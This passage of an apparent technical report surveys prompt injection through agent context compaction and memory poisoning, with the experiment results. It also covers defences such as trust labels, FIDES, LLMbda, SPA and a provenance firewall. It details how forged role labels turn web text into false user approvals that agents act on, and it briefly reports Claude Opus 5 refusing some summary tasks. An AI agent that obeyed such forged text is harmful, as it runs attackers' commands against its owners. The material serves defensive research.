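An owner could do without the note-keeper's summaries, but compaction is harder to avoid because any agent that works long enough fills its context. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works at the security company Pixee, examined compaction in coding agents.

Some harnesses pass messages to the summarising model with each message's role in a separate field. Others flatten the conversation into one string, with the role written as a text label in front of each message. If a web page contains a line that starts with the user's label, nothing in the string distinguishes that line from one the user typed.

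The attack works even if every model behaves as instructed. The summariser is prompted to preserve the user's instructions, so it copies the forged line into that part of the summary. The harness then discards the original conversation, including the tool result that showed where the line came from, and puts the summary into the next context as a user message.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false claim that the user had already approved a setup command in tool output for nine harnesses. Each test used the harness's own summary prompt and method of passing on the conversation, with three models and five runs per model. Another model judged whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own.

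| Harness | How it passes the conversation on | Summaries with the false approval |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed roles | 0 of 15 each |

A separate test confirmed that the forged label caused the misattribution. Under pi's summary prompt, the false statement passed as the user's in 87% of cases with the label and in 6% without it. With typed roles, the statement often still reached the summary in Codex and Continue, but as a document's claim. An owner should want this result, because the agent keeps the claim and a record of where it came from.

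Fifteen trials cannot establish a rate of zero. A harness with a true rate of 18% would still produce 15 clean results about one time in twenty, and pooling all 60 trials only lowers that upper limit to about 5%. In the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues, models followed a passage's style more than its role tag, so a forgery that imitated the user's style might succeed more often against typed roles than this fixed one did.

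Once the false approval was in the summary, it tended to stay. Dabirsiaghi found it in every summary of pi conversations from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens long, though with only three runs at each length. Dabirsiaghi also compacted 54 conversations five times in a row. Repeating the compaction never added or removed the planted text, and it changed whether the text passed as the user's in only two conversations.

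Agents also treated forged instructions much like genuine ones. When the summary contained a forged instruction to leave a file alone, agents planned to avoid that file in 92% of runs, compared with 98% for a genuine instruction and 6% with none. An agent reviewing code could therefore skip the file that contains an attacker's change.

### From a false memory to a command

To find out whether agents would act on the false approval, Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple agent that could run commands. The agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials when the summaries came from short conversations, and in two of five when they came from conversations of 112,000 tokens or more. A genuine approval produced the same rates as the false one at both lengths. The agent was apparently more cautious when the approval was one line in a long summary, but it did not detect the forgery.

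These staged tests leave out much of a real deployment. The conversations were synthetic, and the agent that acted on the summary had not read the web page. It also had no sandbox or approval prompt. Codex's default sandbox, which blocks network access, would have stopped this command. The commands ran only with OpenAI models, partly because Claude Opus 5 refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 attempts. The command was harmless, and in live testing a version that tried to steal credentials never ran, even when the summary contained the approval.

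Dabirsiaghi addressed some of these gaps with a live test, running the actual pi program in a container with a scripted user who asked for help with a failing test. The agent fetched a setup guide from a simulated attacker's server. The guide was the same in clean and poisoned sessions, except for one forged line in the poisoned ones. An attack counted as successful only if the agent declined to run the command before compaction and ran it afterwards.

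This happened in three of six poisoned sessions and none of five clean ones. In a sixth clean session, the agent ran the command before any compaction. These numbers are too small to show by themselves that the forged line had an effect. If it had none, all three successes would still fall in the poisoned group about 12% of the time.

The session logs are more convincing than the count. In one session, the agent read the setup script, noted that it came over an unencrypted connection and would register the machine with an outside service, and declined to run it. The summary kept these concerns but added that the user had now approved the command. The user then asked what was next, and two seconds later the agent ran the command. In the matching clean session, the agent asked for approval.

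In the failed attacks, the agent's refusal had usually survived compaction. Dabirsiaghi then tested transcripts that contained a thorough written inspection of the script. The false approval still entered the summary most of the times it was planted, but the agent ran the command in only 1 of 50 trials. Forged claims that the agent had verified the script did little to help the attacker, because the summariser could compare them with the rest of the transcript. The summariser could not check whether the user had approved something.

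Agents should therefore write down what they checked and why they refused, so that compaction can preserve it. However, the inspection in these trials was scripted and unusually thorough, and the live sessions show that a real inspection can disappear during compaction.

### Repairing the compaction step

The easiest fix is to escape the labels, altering any role label inside tool output so that it can't pass as a real one. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce the attack's success rate to that of unlabelled text, which was 6% with pi's prompt but 28% with a version of Gemini CLI's prompt. None of the experiments tested escaping. Direct evidence supports keeping the roles typed, which four of the nine harnesses already do.

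A second repair checks the summary in code. The harness still has the user's real messages, so it can compare each statement the summary attributes to the user with both those messages and the untrusted text. If the statement is closer to the untrusted text, the harness marks it as unattributed but doesn't delete it. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of 324 legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% and wrongly marked 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was useless because good summaries paraphrase, so at least 72% of legitimate content was wrongly marked.

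The 77% probably overstates how well the check works, because the attacks were written before the check existed, and a forgery that borrowed the user's own phrases would be harder to catch. The legitimate statements also came from only four sessions. Still, the check did better than a warning in the summary prompt. When Dabirsiaghi applied Gemini CLI's rule against injected instructions to flattened text, the share of successful forgeries fell from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model, and from 86% to 60% with a Zhipu model.

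The paper also recommends storing a source with each statement in the summary and no longer presenting the summary as a user message. Dabirsiaghi reported the labelling fault to the maintainers of all five affected harnesses before publication.

The owner of the example team could also keep approvals out of summaries altogether. The harness can store each real approval as a separate record and check that record before a sensitive action. This would also protect genuine instructions, which compaction often loses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the user's constraints, while extracting them separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. It also cites a test in which a harness replaced only old tool results with placeholders. The agent solved as many programming problems as it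 did with summaries, at lower cost. A placeholder removes the stranger's text instead of rewording it, so none of that text can reappear attributed to another source.

### Why filtering the finished summary comes too late

Some owners may prefer to let the note-keeper summarise freely and then scan the summary for anything harmful. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, using hostile language because it is easier to measure than false claims. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions between agents running on GPT-4o mini. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The later agents had identical neutral instructions, and each read a running summary and the message it was answering.

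A standard detector scored every text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. Summaries of the hostile discussions averaged 0.085, and all fell below the threshold. A typical summary might state only that the discussion had become heated. Yet the replies that followed averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. A few replies were far more hostile than the 0.141 average, with the top 5% scoring above 0.93.

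The researchers call the difference between the two averages the sub-threshold propagation gap. If *M* is the summary, *v* is the next reply and tox is the detector's score, the gap is

E[tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < 0.5, hostile] − E[tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < 0.5, constructive].

It measures influence that passes through summaries the detector has approved. Part of the 0.140 gap came from the message each agent was answering, but the gap was still 0.097 when the agents saw only the summary.

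The researchers then compared cleaning the summary with cleaning each message before it entered the summary.

| What the system cleaned | Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.140 |
| The summary | Rewriting | 0.086 |
| The summary | Blocking the update | 0.103 |
| Each message before the summary | Deleting toxic text | 0.0004 |
| Each message before the summary | Rewriting | 0.0006 |

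Cleaning the original messages almost eliminated the gap, but cleaning the summary left most of it because the summary no longer contained the insults that the detector could recognise.

The evidence is weaker for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was only 0.015 without any defence. Cleaning the messages reduced the gap to 0.005 and cleaning the summary reduced it to 0.003, but the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Cleaning the messages lowered the overall hostility of later replies more than cleaning the summary did. Wang and colleagues present the work as evidence of a mechanism, since the discussions were simulated and a single detector produced all the scores.

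These summaries were arguably accurate, since the discussions had become heated and an agent that joins an argument may need to know that. But even an accurate summary can pass on the influence of its source. For example, a note-keeper that faithfully reports an alarming web page may make the planner more cautious about a package than the facts justify. The experiment did not test this kind of effect on decisions.

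Early filtering works on insults because a detector can recognise them in the original. In the example team, however, the false advice about the package looked like an ordinary sentence from the start, so a content filter would probably pass it both before and after the summary.

### Contamination without an attacker

All of these controls are more complicated because the problem doesn't always come from an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people and apply what they learn from one person to others. One user might ask for the number of patients "last year" and explain that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation, so another user who asks the same question but means the calendar year gets the wrong number.

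The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Of these, 25 concerned two hospital databases and 9 concerned a simulated Slack workspace. They sorted the conventions into three types:

- a semantic convention changes what a word means, as with "last year";
- a transformation convention changes how the agent presents or processes a result, for example by rounding costs to the nearest dollar;
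- a procedural convention changes the method, for example by counting each patient once when a later user wants every occurrence.

Each convention was paired with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could otherwise complete correctly. The earlier conversation caused errors in 60% of the later runs on one hospital database, 71% on the other and 57% in the workspace.

These rates show what happens once an agent retrieves a convention that doesn't apply, not how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The researchers chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones. The hospital agent also retrieved four of the five entries in its memory for each question, so it was very likely to find the misleading one.

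Many of the errors were hard to notice. On one hospital database, the agent gave a confident wrong answer in 98% of failures and no answer in the other 2%. On the other database, where the data was more complex, it gave no answer in 41% of failures.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each interaction before storage, removing personal conventions and keeping the general content. If it couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. Contamination in the workspace fell from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the agent also stored the code it had written for each question, and the rewriting left most of that code unchanged.

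In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code calculated the highest value minus the lowest. The rewriting step removed the user's request from the stored question, so the entry looked clean, but the code remained. When someone else asked for the actual change from the first value to the last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

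Something similar could easily happen in the example team. Suppose the owner asks for the previous version of a package because one customer's demonstration machine can't run the new one. The planner writes a small script that selects that version. The owner later deletes the note about the demonstration, but the script keeps selecting the old version for every customer. No web page was involved, and the request had level 3 authority, so an integrity level would not have prevented the mistake. The note and the script also needed a scope and an expiry date.

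### What the finished text can still reveal

Inspecting a finished note is still worthwhile because it can reveal some problems, such as a statement that contradicts the owner's settings. A reader can also see an attribution such as "a blog post claims" if the note-keeper kept it.

The origin itself may be impossible to recover. In the pairs that Zhan and colleagues constructed, an authorised history *H*⁺ and an unauthorised one *H*⁻ can produce exactly the same memory *m*. Let *g* be any check that reads only the finished text. Then

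*C*(*H*⁺) = *C*(*H*⁻) = *m* implies *g*(*C*(*H*⁺)) = *g*(*C*(*H*⁻)) = *g*(*m*),

where *C* is the step that writes the memory. The check must either accept both or reject both. If the owner and the blog post both led to the note "stay on the previous version", a check that blocks the stranger's advice also blocks the owner's order. A more capable model does not help, because the difference is no longer in the text.

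Searching the text for traces of its source is unreliable for the same reason. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a confidential project named Titan. A note about a critical bug in Titan's authentication is reworded as a note about "an authentication issue in flagship project", and then as one about improved login security. A filter that searches for the name "Titan" finds nothing after the first rewording, although the information is still about that project.

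The text may also name the wrong source. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attack in which a single planted document leads a model to give a false answer and cite a different, trusted source for it. The cited source is relevant to the question but contains no evidence for the answer. A citation therefore helps only if someone checks that the source supports the answer.

Comparing the summary with the original conversation recovers more about where content came from, as Dabirsiaghi's check did for statements attributed to the user. The harness must keep the original for this, and the comparison becomes harder with each rewording. In the multi-agent pipelines tested in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), unsupported claims changed as agents passed them on as plain text, so the last version may not closely match the first.

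The harness can avoid having to work out the source later by recording it when the content arrives and storing that record outside the text, as the memory firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) does. For the advice about the package, the harness should record the source when the researcher fetches the web page, before any agent rewords it.

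## Carrying trust labels through an agent's work

Once a harness has recorded where a web page came from, it can carry that record through every later step as a label, and rewording the text will not remove it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness gives incoming content an integrity level according to the channel it arrived on. Text from the web-reading tool gets level 1, whatever the text claims about itself.
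2. The harness stores the label as metadata that no agent can write, so a sentence such as "the owner approved this" has no effect on it.
3. Every derived item gets the lowest level among its inputs. The harness usually cannot tell which parts of its context a model used, so every passage in the context counts as an input.
4. Before a consequential tool call, the harness compares the label on the call with the level the action requires. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

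### The false claim with labels attached

The table follows the false claim about the package server through the example team. Each agent starts a new session at its normal level.

| Step | Effect on the agent's context | Level of what the agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher fetches the page and writes to the findings file | Stays at 1 | Finding, 1 |
| The note-keeper summarises the findings | Falls from 2 to 1 | Entry in candidate memory, 1 |
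| The planner looks up the entry and writes the release plan | Falls from 2 to 1 | Release plan, 1 |
| The release agent reads the plan and asks to change the package server | Falls from 3 to 1 | Tool call, 1 |

Changing the server requires level 3, so the harness blocks the call, however the note-keeper worded its summary.

The certified command would have rejected this address anyway. Labels matter more for the bad advice to stay on an older version of a package, because that command accepts it. The version number is still labeled level 1 when it reaches the release agent.

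The whole plan is labeled untrusted because the planner wrote all of it after reading one web-derived entry. The owner therefore can't tell from the labels which field to check. To separate the doubtful field from the rest, the harness has to keep the web text out of the planner's context.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called FIDES, which labels the main model's context with the lowest level of any message in it. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks the label on each part and adds the parts at or above the context's level to the context as usual. It stores any lower part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a planner searched team memory while its context was at level 2, it would see the internal notes in full, but only a name such as `#memory_3`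 in place of the web-derived note.

The model can give a variable's name to a tool without reading the content. FIDES substitutes the content just before the call and keeps its label, so the parts of one call can have different levels. A policy might require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text in the body. With higher levels meaning more trusted, the result of a call to tool *f* gets the level

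*i*(result) = min(*i*(call), *i*(*a*₁), …, *i*(*a*ₙ), *i*(*d*)),

where *i*(call) is the level of the context in which the model chose the tool, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the arguments, and *i*(*d*) is the lowest level of any stored data the tool reads.

When a task requires the hidden content, the model can open the variable, which lowers the model's context to the variable's trust level. It can also send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, a separate model with no tools. The answer is stored in a new variable with the lowest trust level among the inputs used to produce it. An injected command might affect what the quarantined model writes, but that model cannot carry it out.

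FIDES can also restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as true or false or one item from a list. It enforces the format with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any other output. The label then records the format as well as the level, because a short answer has little room for an attacker's text. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *k* items at most log₂ *k* bits.

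Suppose someone asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model first has the quarantined model answer, true or false, whether any email requests a meeting, and opens only that answer. If it is true, the main model has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading the emails. Opening the answer technically puts untrusted content into the main model's context. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept this, since a single true or false is unlikely to contain an injected instruction.

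The planner could choose a package version in the same way. It would ask the quarantined model which version on the approved list the notes recommend, and put the answer into the plan without reading it. The version field would then be at level 1 and the rest of the plan at level 2, so the owner would know which part to check.

Limiting the form of a quarantined model's answer protects the main model from injected commands, but a misled quarantined model can still pick the wrong item. A single bit is enough to select a flawed version over a sound one, so a policy should accept short untrusted answers only if every possible answer is safe.

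### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent, which puts every tool result straight into its context, and with a stricter design that hides untrusted results and gives the model no way to read them. The attacks were injected instructions that named the tools to call.

| Design | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
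|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| Hidden results, no reading | 47% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are averages over four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

With checks on, even the basic agent resisted every attack, so hiding was not necessary for security. Hiding did let the agent complete more tasks under the checks, though 50% is still far below the 84% that an unprotected agent completed. Without checks, hiding reduced task completion. FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent, a much larger loss than the 6.3% in the paper's introduction.

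Some of this loss came from the model. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and opened content it did not need. With checks on, FIDES completed only 41% of the travel tasks, compared with 73% for the basic agent. This happened because many travel tools could safely run on untrusted content, so hiding it only made the work harder. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of those tasks. Across all four settings, FIDES with o1 completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent.

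A better model will not recover the rest, because many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The zero in the last column depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. An owner has to assign labels without knowing where the attacks will come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that changed only the agent's text and not its actions. That is reasonable for one agent answering one person, but in a team a false sentence in a summary can mislead the next agent. The tests also left out constrained decoding, so they don't measure how safe the short answers are.

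### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. As of June 2026, the feature was experimental and worked only in Python. Developers label the content each tool returns and can mark a tool, such as one that writes files, as restricted. If an agent calls a restricted tool after reading untrusted text, the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. A dry-run mode carries the labels along without blocking anything, which would suit the trial week of auditing described earlier.

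By default, the framework is cautious about integrity. It treats a tool's output as untrusted if the developer forgot to label it, and it hides untrusted output from the main model. It is more permissive about confidentiality, treating unlabelled output as public.

The only two integrity values are trusted and untrusted, so the example team's owner would have to choose one for internal notes. Marking them trusted would let them drive a release, but marking them untrusted would mean the planner could do little without approval.

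A developer can declare everything a tool returns trusted or untrusted, and this declaration replaces the combined label of the tool's inputs. Microsoft intends this setting for tools that bring in new data. If a developer declared the team-memory search trusted, every note derived from untrusted web content would come back labeled trusted. It is safer to store a label with each note and have the search tool return both. The framework supports this by letting a tool label each returned item separately.

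Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item keeps the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer removes it. It is considering labels that apply to single messages, and labels that relax when the harness compacts the conversation. Relaxing labels at compaction could be dangerous, because in Dabirsiaghi's experiments compaction turned a stranger's claim into the user's approval.

### Separate contexts for separate sources

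Like hiding text, splitting the work into separate contexts slows label creep. Suppose the planner writes a task for each of 20 entries in team memory, 3 of which come from the web. In a single context, every task it writes after opening the first web entry is at level 1. If the entries are in random order, only about 4 of the 17 tasks based on internal entries keep level 2 on average. With a new context for each entry, all 17 keep level 2.

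*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides commands for this in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The `fork` command runs a step on a copy of the conversation and discards the copy afterward. The main conversation keeps its label, and the returned value has its own. The `clear` command empties the conversation. FIDES has a fixed division between a main model and a quarantined one, while an LLMbda program can create an isolated conversation wherever it needs one.

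An agent has to fork before it reads the untrusted text, because the copy starts with everything already in the conversation. Splitting also does not help when a conclusion draws on several sources. If the planner has to weigh all 20 entries to choose a release date, the date is at level 1 no matter how many contexts the planner used.

Another method, described by Costa and colleagues, identifies the messages that influenced a model's response and generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a higher trust label because the untrusted messages were not in its context. This method requires an extra model call for each response, and FIDES does not use it.

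### Labels on the claims inside a note

A single note can mix claims from several sources, such as the owner's decision to release on Friday and a blog post's advice about which version to use. One trust label for the whole note gives either the advice too much authority or the decision too little.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which sets a limit for each claim separately. A claim here is a part of a note that supplies something a tool call would use, such as an address, a file or an account. For a claim *q*, let supp(*q*) be the set of observations that support it. The rule is

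auth(*q*) ≤ min{auth(*o*) : *o* ∈ supp(*q*)},

where auth is authority, on a scale that runs from unknown through external, trusted tool, user history and user-confirmed to system. A claim can have more authority than its weakest source only if the platform has recorded an approval for the same user, target, kind of action and scope.

When an agent proposes a tool call, the firewall finds the claims behind it. If the call cites particular notes, the firewall uses those. Otherwise it compares the call's arguments with the addresses, files and accounts recorded in each note's metadata. If several notes match, the firewall goes by the one with the least authority. If the match is only partial or there is none, it considers every note the agent retrieved. A stranger's address therefore doesn't gain the user's authority just because the agent also retrieved an unrelated note that the user confirmed.

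A gate then compares that authority with the risk of the action:

| Action | Least authority required |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Posting, sending email, deleting files, paying, changing a password | User-confirmed |

In the example team, the release agent could read the note about the package server but could not install anything from that server, because installation falls under the last row. This decision does not involve a model.

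To test the firewall, the researchers had a language model turn an agent's observations into notes, then gave the notes to the agent in a later task. With notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, 30 hand-designed attacks succeeded 93% of the time without a defence and never with the firewall. All 12 legitimate, user-confirmed actions still went through. In a larger test built from records of AgentDojo runs, none of 629 attacks passed the gate, while a filter that looked for dangerous text let 52% through.

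Removing parts of the system showed that it needs both the labels and the gate. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, the attack success rate was 87% without a defence. Filtering the finished notes for signs of the source left the rate at 87%, because the notes no longer contained any. When the researchers told the memory writer to mention sources in the text but left out the gate, the rate was 97%. A gate without reliable source records stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in most of the tests.

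An agent's memory can be unsafe even when few attacks succeed. In 96 attacks adapted to AgentDojo's tools, again with notes by Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% succeeded in the later task, but 99.0% of the notes presented the stranger's content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes for the same cases, every note was laundered and 49% of the attacks succeeded. Tests should therefore measure how often notes misstate their source, as well as how often an agent acts on them.

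The firewall's perfect scores are partly due to how the tests were designed. The gate checks for a recorded confirmation, which the legitimate actions had and the attacks lacked. The tests show that the software applies its rule correctly and that the rule still works after a model has rewritten the text. They don't show how often a real platform would record the right source.

The researchers measured what happens when records are wrong or missing. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of risky actions were mislabelled as harmless. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. Legitimate actions also failed when the agent's search did not retrieve the note that recorded the confirmation.

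All the tests used a single agent, and the paper lists transferring authority between agents as an open problem. In a team of agents, the label has to stay attached to each message as well as each note. The firewall also checks one action at a time, so it could miss harm that results from a series of low-risk steps.

### When a trusted tool passes on untrusted content

A system can label every channel correctly and still fail if it gives a tool's output the tool's own level. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with a memory called Nous. For each fact, such as which database a project uses, Nous stores a probability for every candidate answer. A new report changes these probabilities according to its reliability,

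*r* = min(provenance, content),

where provenance is a trust score for the channel and content is a score for how confident the wording sounds. Confident wording therefore cannot raise a report above the trust its channel deserves. This matters because the wording is easy to fake. Singh's own scoring model gave authoritative false statements an average of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25.

In the main simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The memory being tested never settled on the false value. Three simpler kinds of memory, which either kept the latest report, counted reports or relied on their wording, all settled on it every time the attacker sent 50.

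Singh then passed the same false reports through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack success rate rose from zero to 100% when the reports took on the tool's high score, and returned to zero when they kept the low score of their original source. The memory and the attack were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from which score the reports carried.

Singh's test supplied the correct label directly, so the zero shows how much accurate labels would help, but not that a real harness can produce them. Nous does not track content through tools, and Singh calls that tracking the hard part and leaves it for later work. The protection also failed once the channel's trust score rose above about 0.55.

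Keeping the low score also reduced accuracy, from 100% to an average of 54%, when correct information arrived through a channel with a score of 0.3. The formula may have another weakness. If there are only two candidate answers, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). A reliability of 0.2 cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value, so the report counts as evidence against that answer. An attacker could apparently weaken a true belief by repeating it through a distrusted channel, though Singh does not report testing this. A label that only blocks actions avoids this problem because it does not treat untrusted text as evidence for or against a claim.

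### Choices that copy no text

Real label trackers can miss Denning's implicit flows, in which a choice carries influence but copies no text. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, which has a model write a program and then tracks labels as the program runs. Their example leaks a secret bank balance, but the same pattern works for integrity. Suppose the planner writes this program:

```
wait = true
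deploy = true
if page_recommends_release: wait = false
if wait: deploy = false
if deploy: start the release
```

The value `page_recommends_release` comes from a web page and is at level 1. Everything else starts at level 3. If `page_recommends_release` is true, the program sets `wait` to false and the tracker lowers `wait` to level 1. The program then skips the next assignment, so `deploy` stays true and at level 3, and the release starts.

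If the page's value is false, `wait` keeps its original value and stays at level 3. The program sets `deploy` to false, also at level 3, and nothing happens. The page's value determines whether the team releases its software, but `deploy` is labeled fully trusted in both cases. The tracker does not detect this influence because it lowers a variable's label only when an assignment runs.

LLMbda closes the gap by labeling the current point in the program as well as each value. Inside a branch that depends on level 1 content, that label is 1, and the program may not change anything that has a higher level. The attempt to change `wait` would therefore stop the program. The same rule protects the agent's conversation, so a program cannot use a web page's content to decide whether to add a message to a trusted conversation.

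Stopping the program still reveals up to one bit per run, because an observer can see that it stopped. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracker runs inside an ordinary retry loop that carries no labels, so an attacker could repeat the test and extract a whole secret one bit at a time. A retry after a blocked call therefore needs the same label checks as the first attempt.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs in which a model writes and runs new code. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in untrusted content, and let *μ* and *ν* be the probabilities of their trusted outcomes. Then

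Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ ½(div(*μ*) + div(*ν*)),

where Δ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the probability that a run ends without an outcome because a check stopped it or because it never finished. If every run finishes, both div terms are zero and untrusted content has no effect at all on trusted outcomes. The proof makes no assumption about how the model behaves, since every reply takes the label of the conversation that produced it. Proof-checking software verified the theorem for the same program that calls the model.

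On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one of the benchmark's four settings. The guarantee also covers only what happens inside the language, so an agent that runs shell commands can pass information through files and programs that LLMbda does not track.

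FIDES's narrower guarantee covers content that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could learn from the order of the calls. FIDES labels each call with the trust level of the context in which the model chose it, so it would block a release that the model started after reading a web page. But it checks only the calls the model makes, so it would not catch a page that persuades the model not to make a call, such as one that puts an unsafe release on hold.

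### Agents that keep results between requests

A label also has to persist from one request to the next. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If an attacker has put a different bank account on the invoice, the payment goes to the attacker, although the agent did what the user asked on both days.

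SPA has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, questioning a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Software then works through the plan and computes the level of each step *s*,

*i*(*s*) = min(*i*(pc), *i*(*x*₁), …, *i*(*x*ₙ)),

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the values that the step uses and pc stands for the decisions that led to it. If any tool call falls below its required level, SPA rejects the whole plan before anything has happened. The check covers both sides of every branch, including the side that will not run. The language also does not let a plan change a variable after setting it, so nobody could write the `wait` and `deploy` program in it.

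After a request, SPA stores each result's content and label with a short description. Later plans can use the description, which the model wrote before it saw any tool output, so an attacker's text cannot get into it. SPA retrieves the content only while a plan is running, and the content keeps its original label. On Tuesday, the bank account is still labeled untrusted, so SPA refuses the payment.

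It would also refuse an honest invoice, and this strictness reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. SPA completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them. In a version of the benchmark where later requests depend on earlier ones, the rate fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. With checks on, the attack success rate was zero in the original benchmark and 0.2% in the extended one. Most task failures were plans that used outside information for an action that required trusted input. Memory was a smaller problem. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 90% of the time with checks on and 95% without.

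When SPA rejects a plan, it returns no reason to the model and does not allow a retry, so the user has to make a new request. This avoids the kind of leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop.

SPA treats the user's request as trusted and gives the request's label to anything the model writes directly into the plan. The assumption that requests are trusted needs to change for a team of agents, where the release agent gets its requests from the planner. The release agent's harness should give each request the level of the release plan that contains it. Otherwise the false server address would enter the new plan at level 3.

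### Agents whose context the owner cannot see

All these systems need access to the agent's context or control over the program it runs. An owner who uses a vendor's hosted agent may have neither. The owner can then label only the agent's incoming and outgoing messages and the tool calls that pass through the owner's software.

The owner can treat such an agent as one large tool. SPA gives each tool a baseline level for its output, because a tool may read untrusted sources of its own. Applied to an opaque agent, the rule is

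*i*(output) = min(*i*(*m*₁), …, *i*(*m*ₙ), *b*),

where *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are all the messages the agent has received and *b* is the level of the least trusted source it can reach by itself. If the agent can browse the web, *b* is 1 and so is everything it produces. If it has no outside access and has received only level 2 messages, its output can stay at level 2.

This rule is crude, but it applies however the agent works internally. The owner needs an accurate value for *b*, which can change when a vendor's update adds web search or new connections. A hosted agent with permanent memory should also keep its lowest level between conversations until the owner deletes that memory.

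The owner can check tool calls at a gateway outside the agent, such as the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi describe. The gateway can compare a call's arguments with the labelled messages the agent received, much as the memory firewall compares them with notes. An exact match is useful mainly because it can show the person reviewing the call which message an address came from. It cannot show that trusted messages alone led the agent to use that address, so the call should still take its level from the formula.

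If the hosted agent can deploy software through its own connection to the server, no call passes through the gateway and the labels have no effect. The owner should therefore keep the deployment credentials only in the gateway.

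## Raising the trust of content: approval, corroboration and promotion

Every rule so far either keeps content at its integrity level or lowers it. Under such rules, nothing the researcher finds on the web can change a release unless the owner retypes it. A defence from Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for attacks that lie dormant in an email agent's memory, gives an idea of how much ordinary work such rules can block. It stops the agent from sending anything once it has read an email or retrieved a memory that derives from one. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence with seven models and several kinds of memory. It combined seven scores for ordinary work into an average that drops to zero if any one score does, and the defence averaged zero in every configuration.

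Endorsement is a deliberate, authorised decision to raise the integrity level of content. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) explains that programming languages with built-in security labels added endorsement because strict noninterference was too inflexible for realistic applications. But each endorsement permits a flow that the labels would otherwise stop, so attackers will target endorsements.

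### When an endorsement is safe

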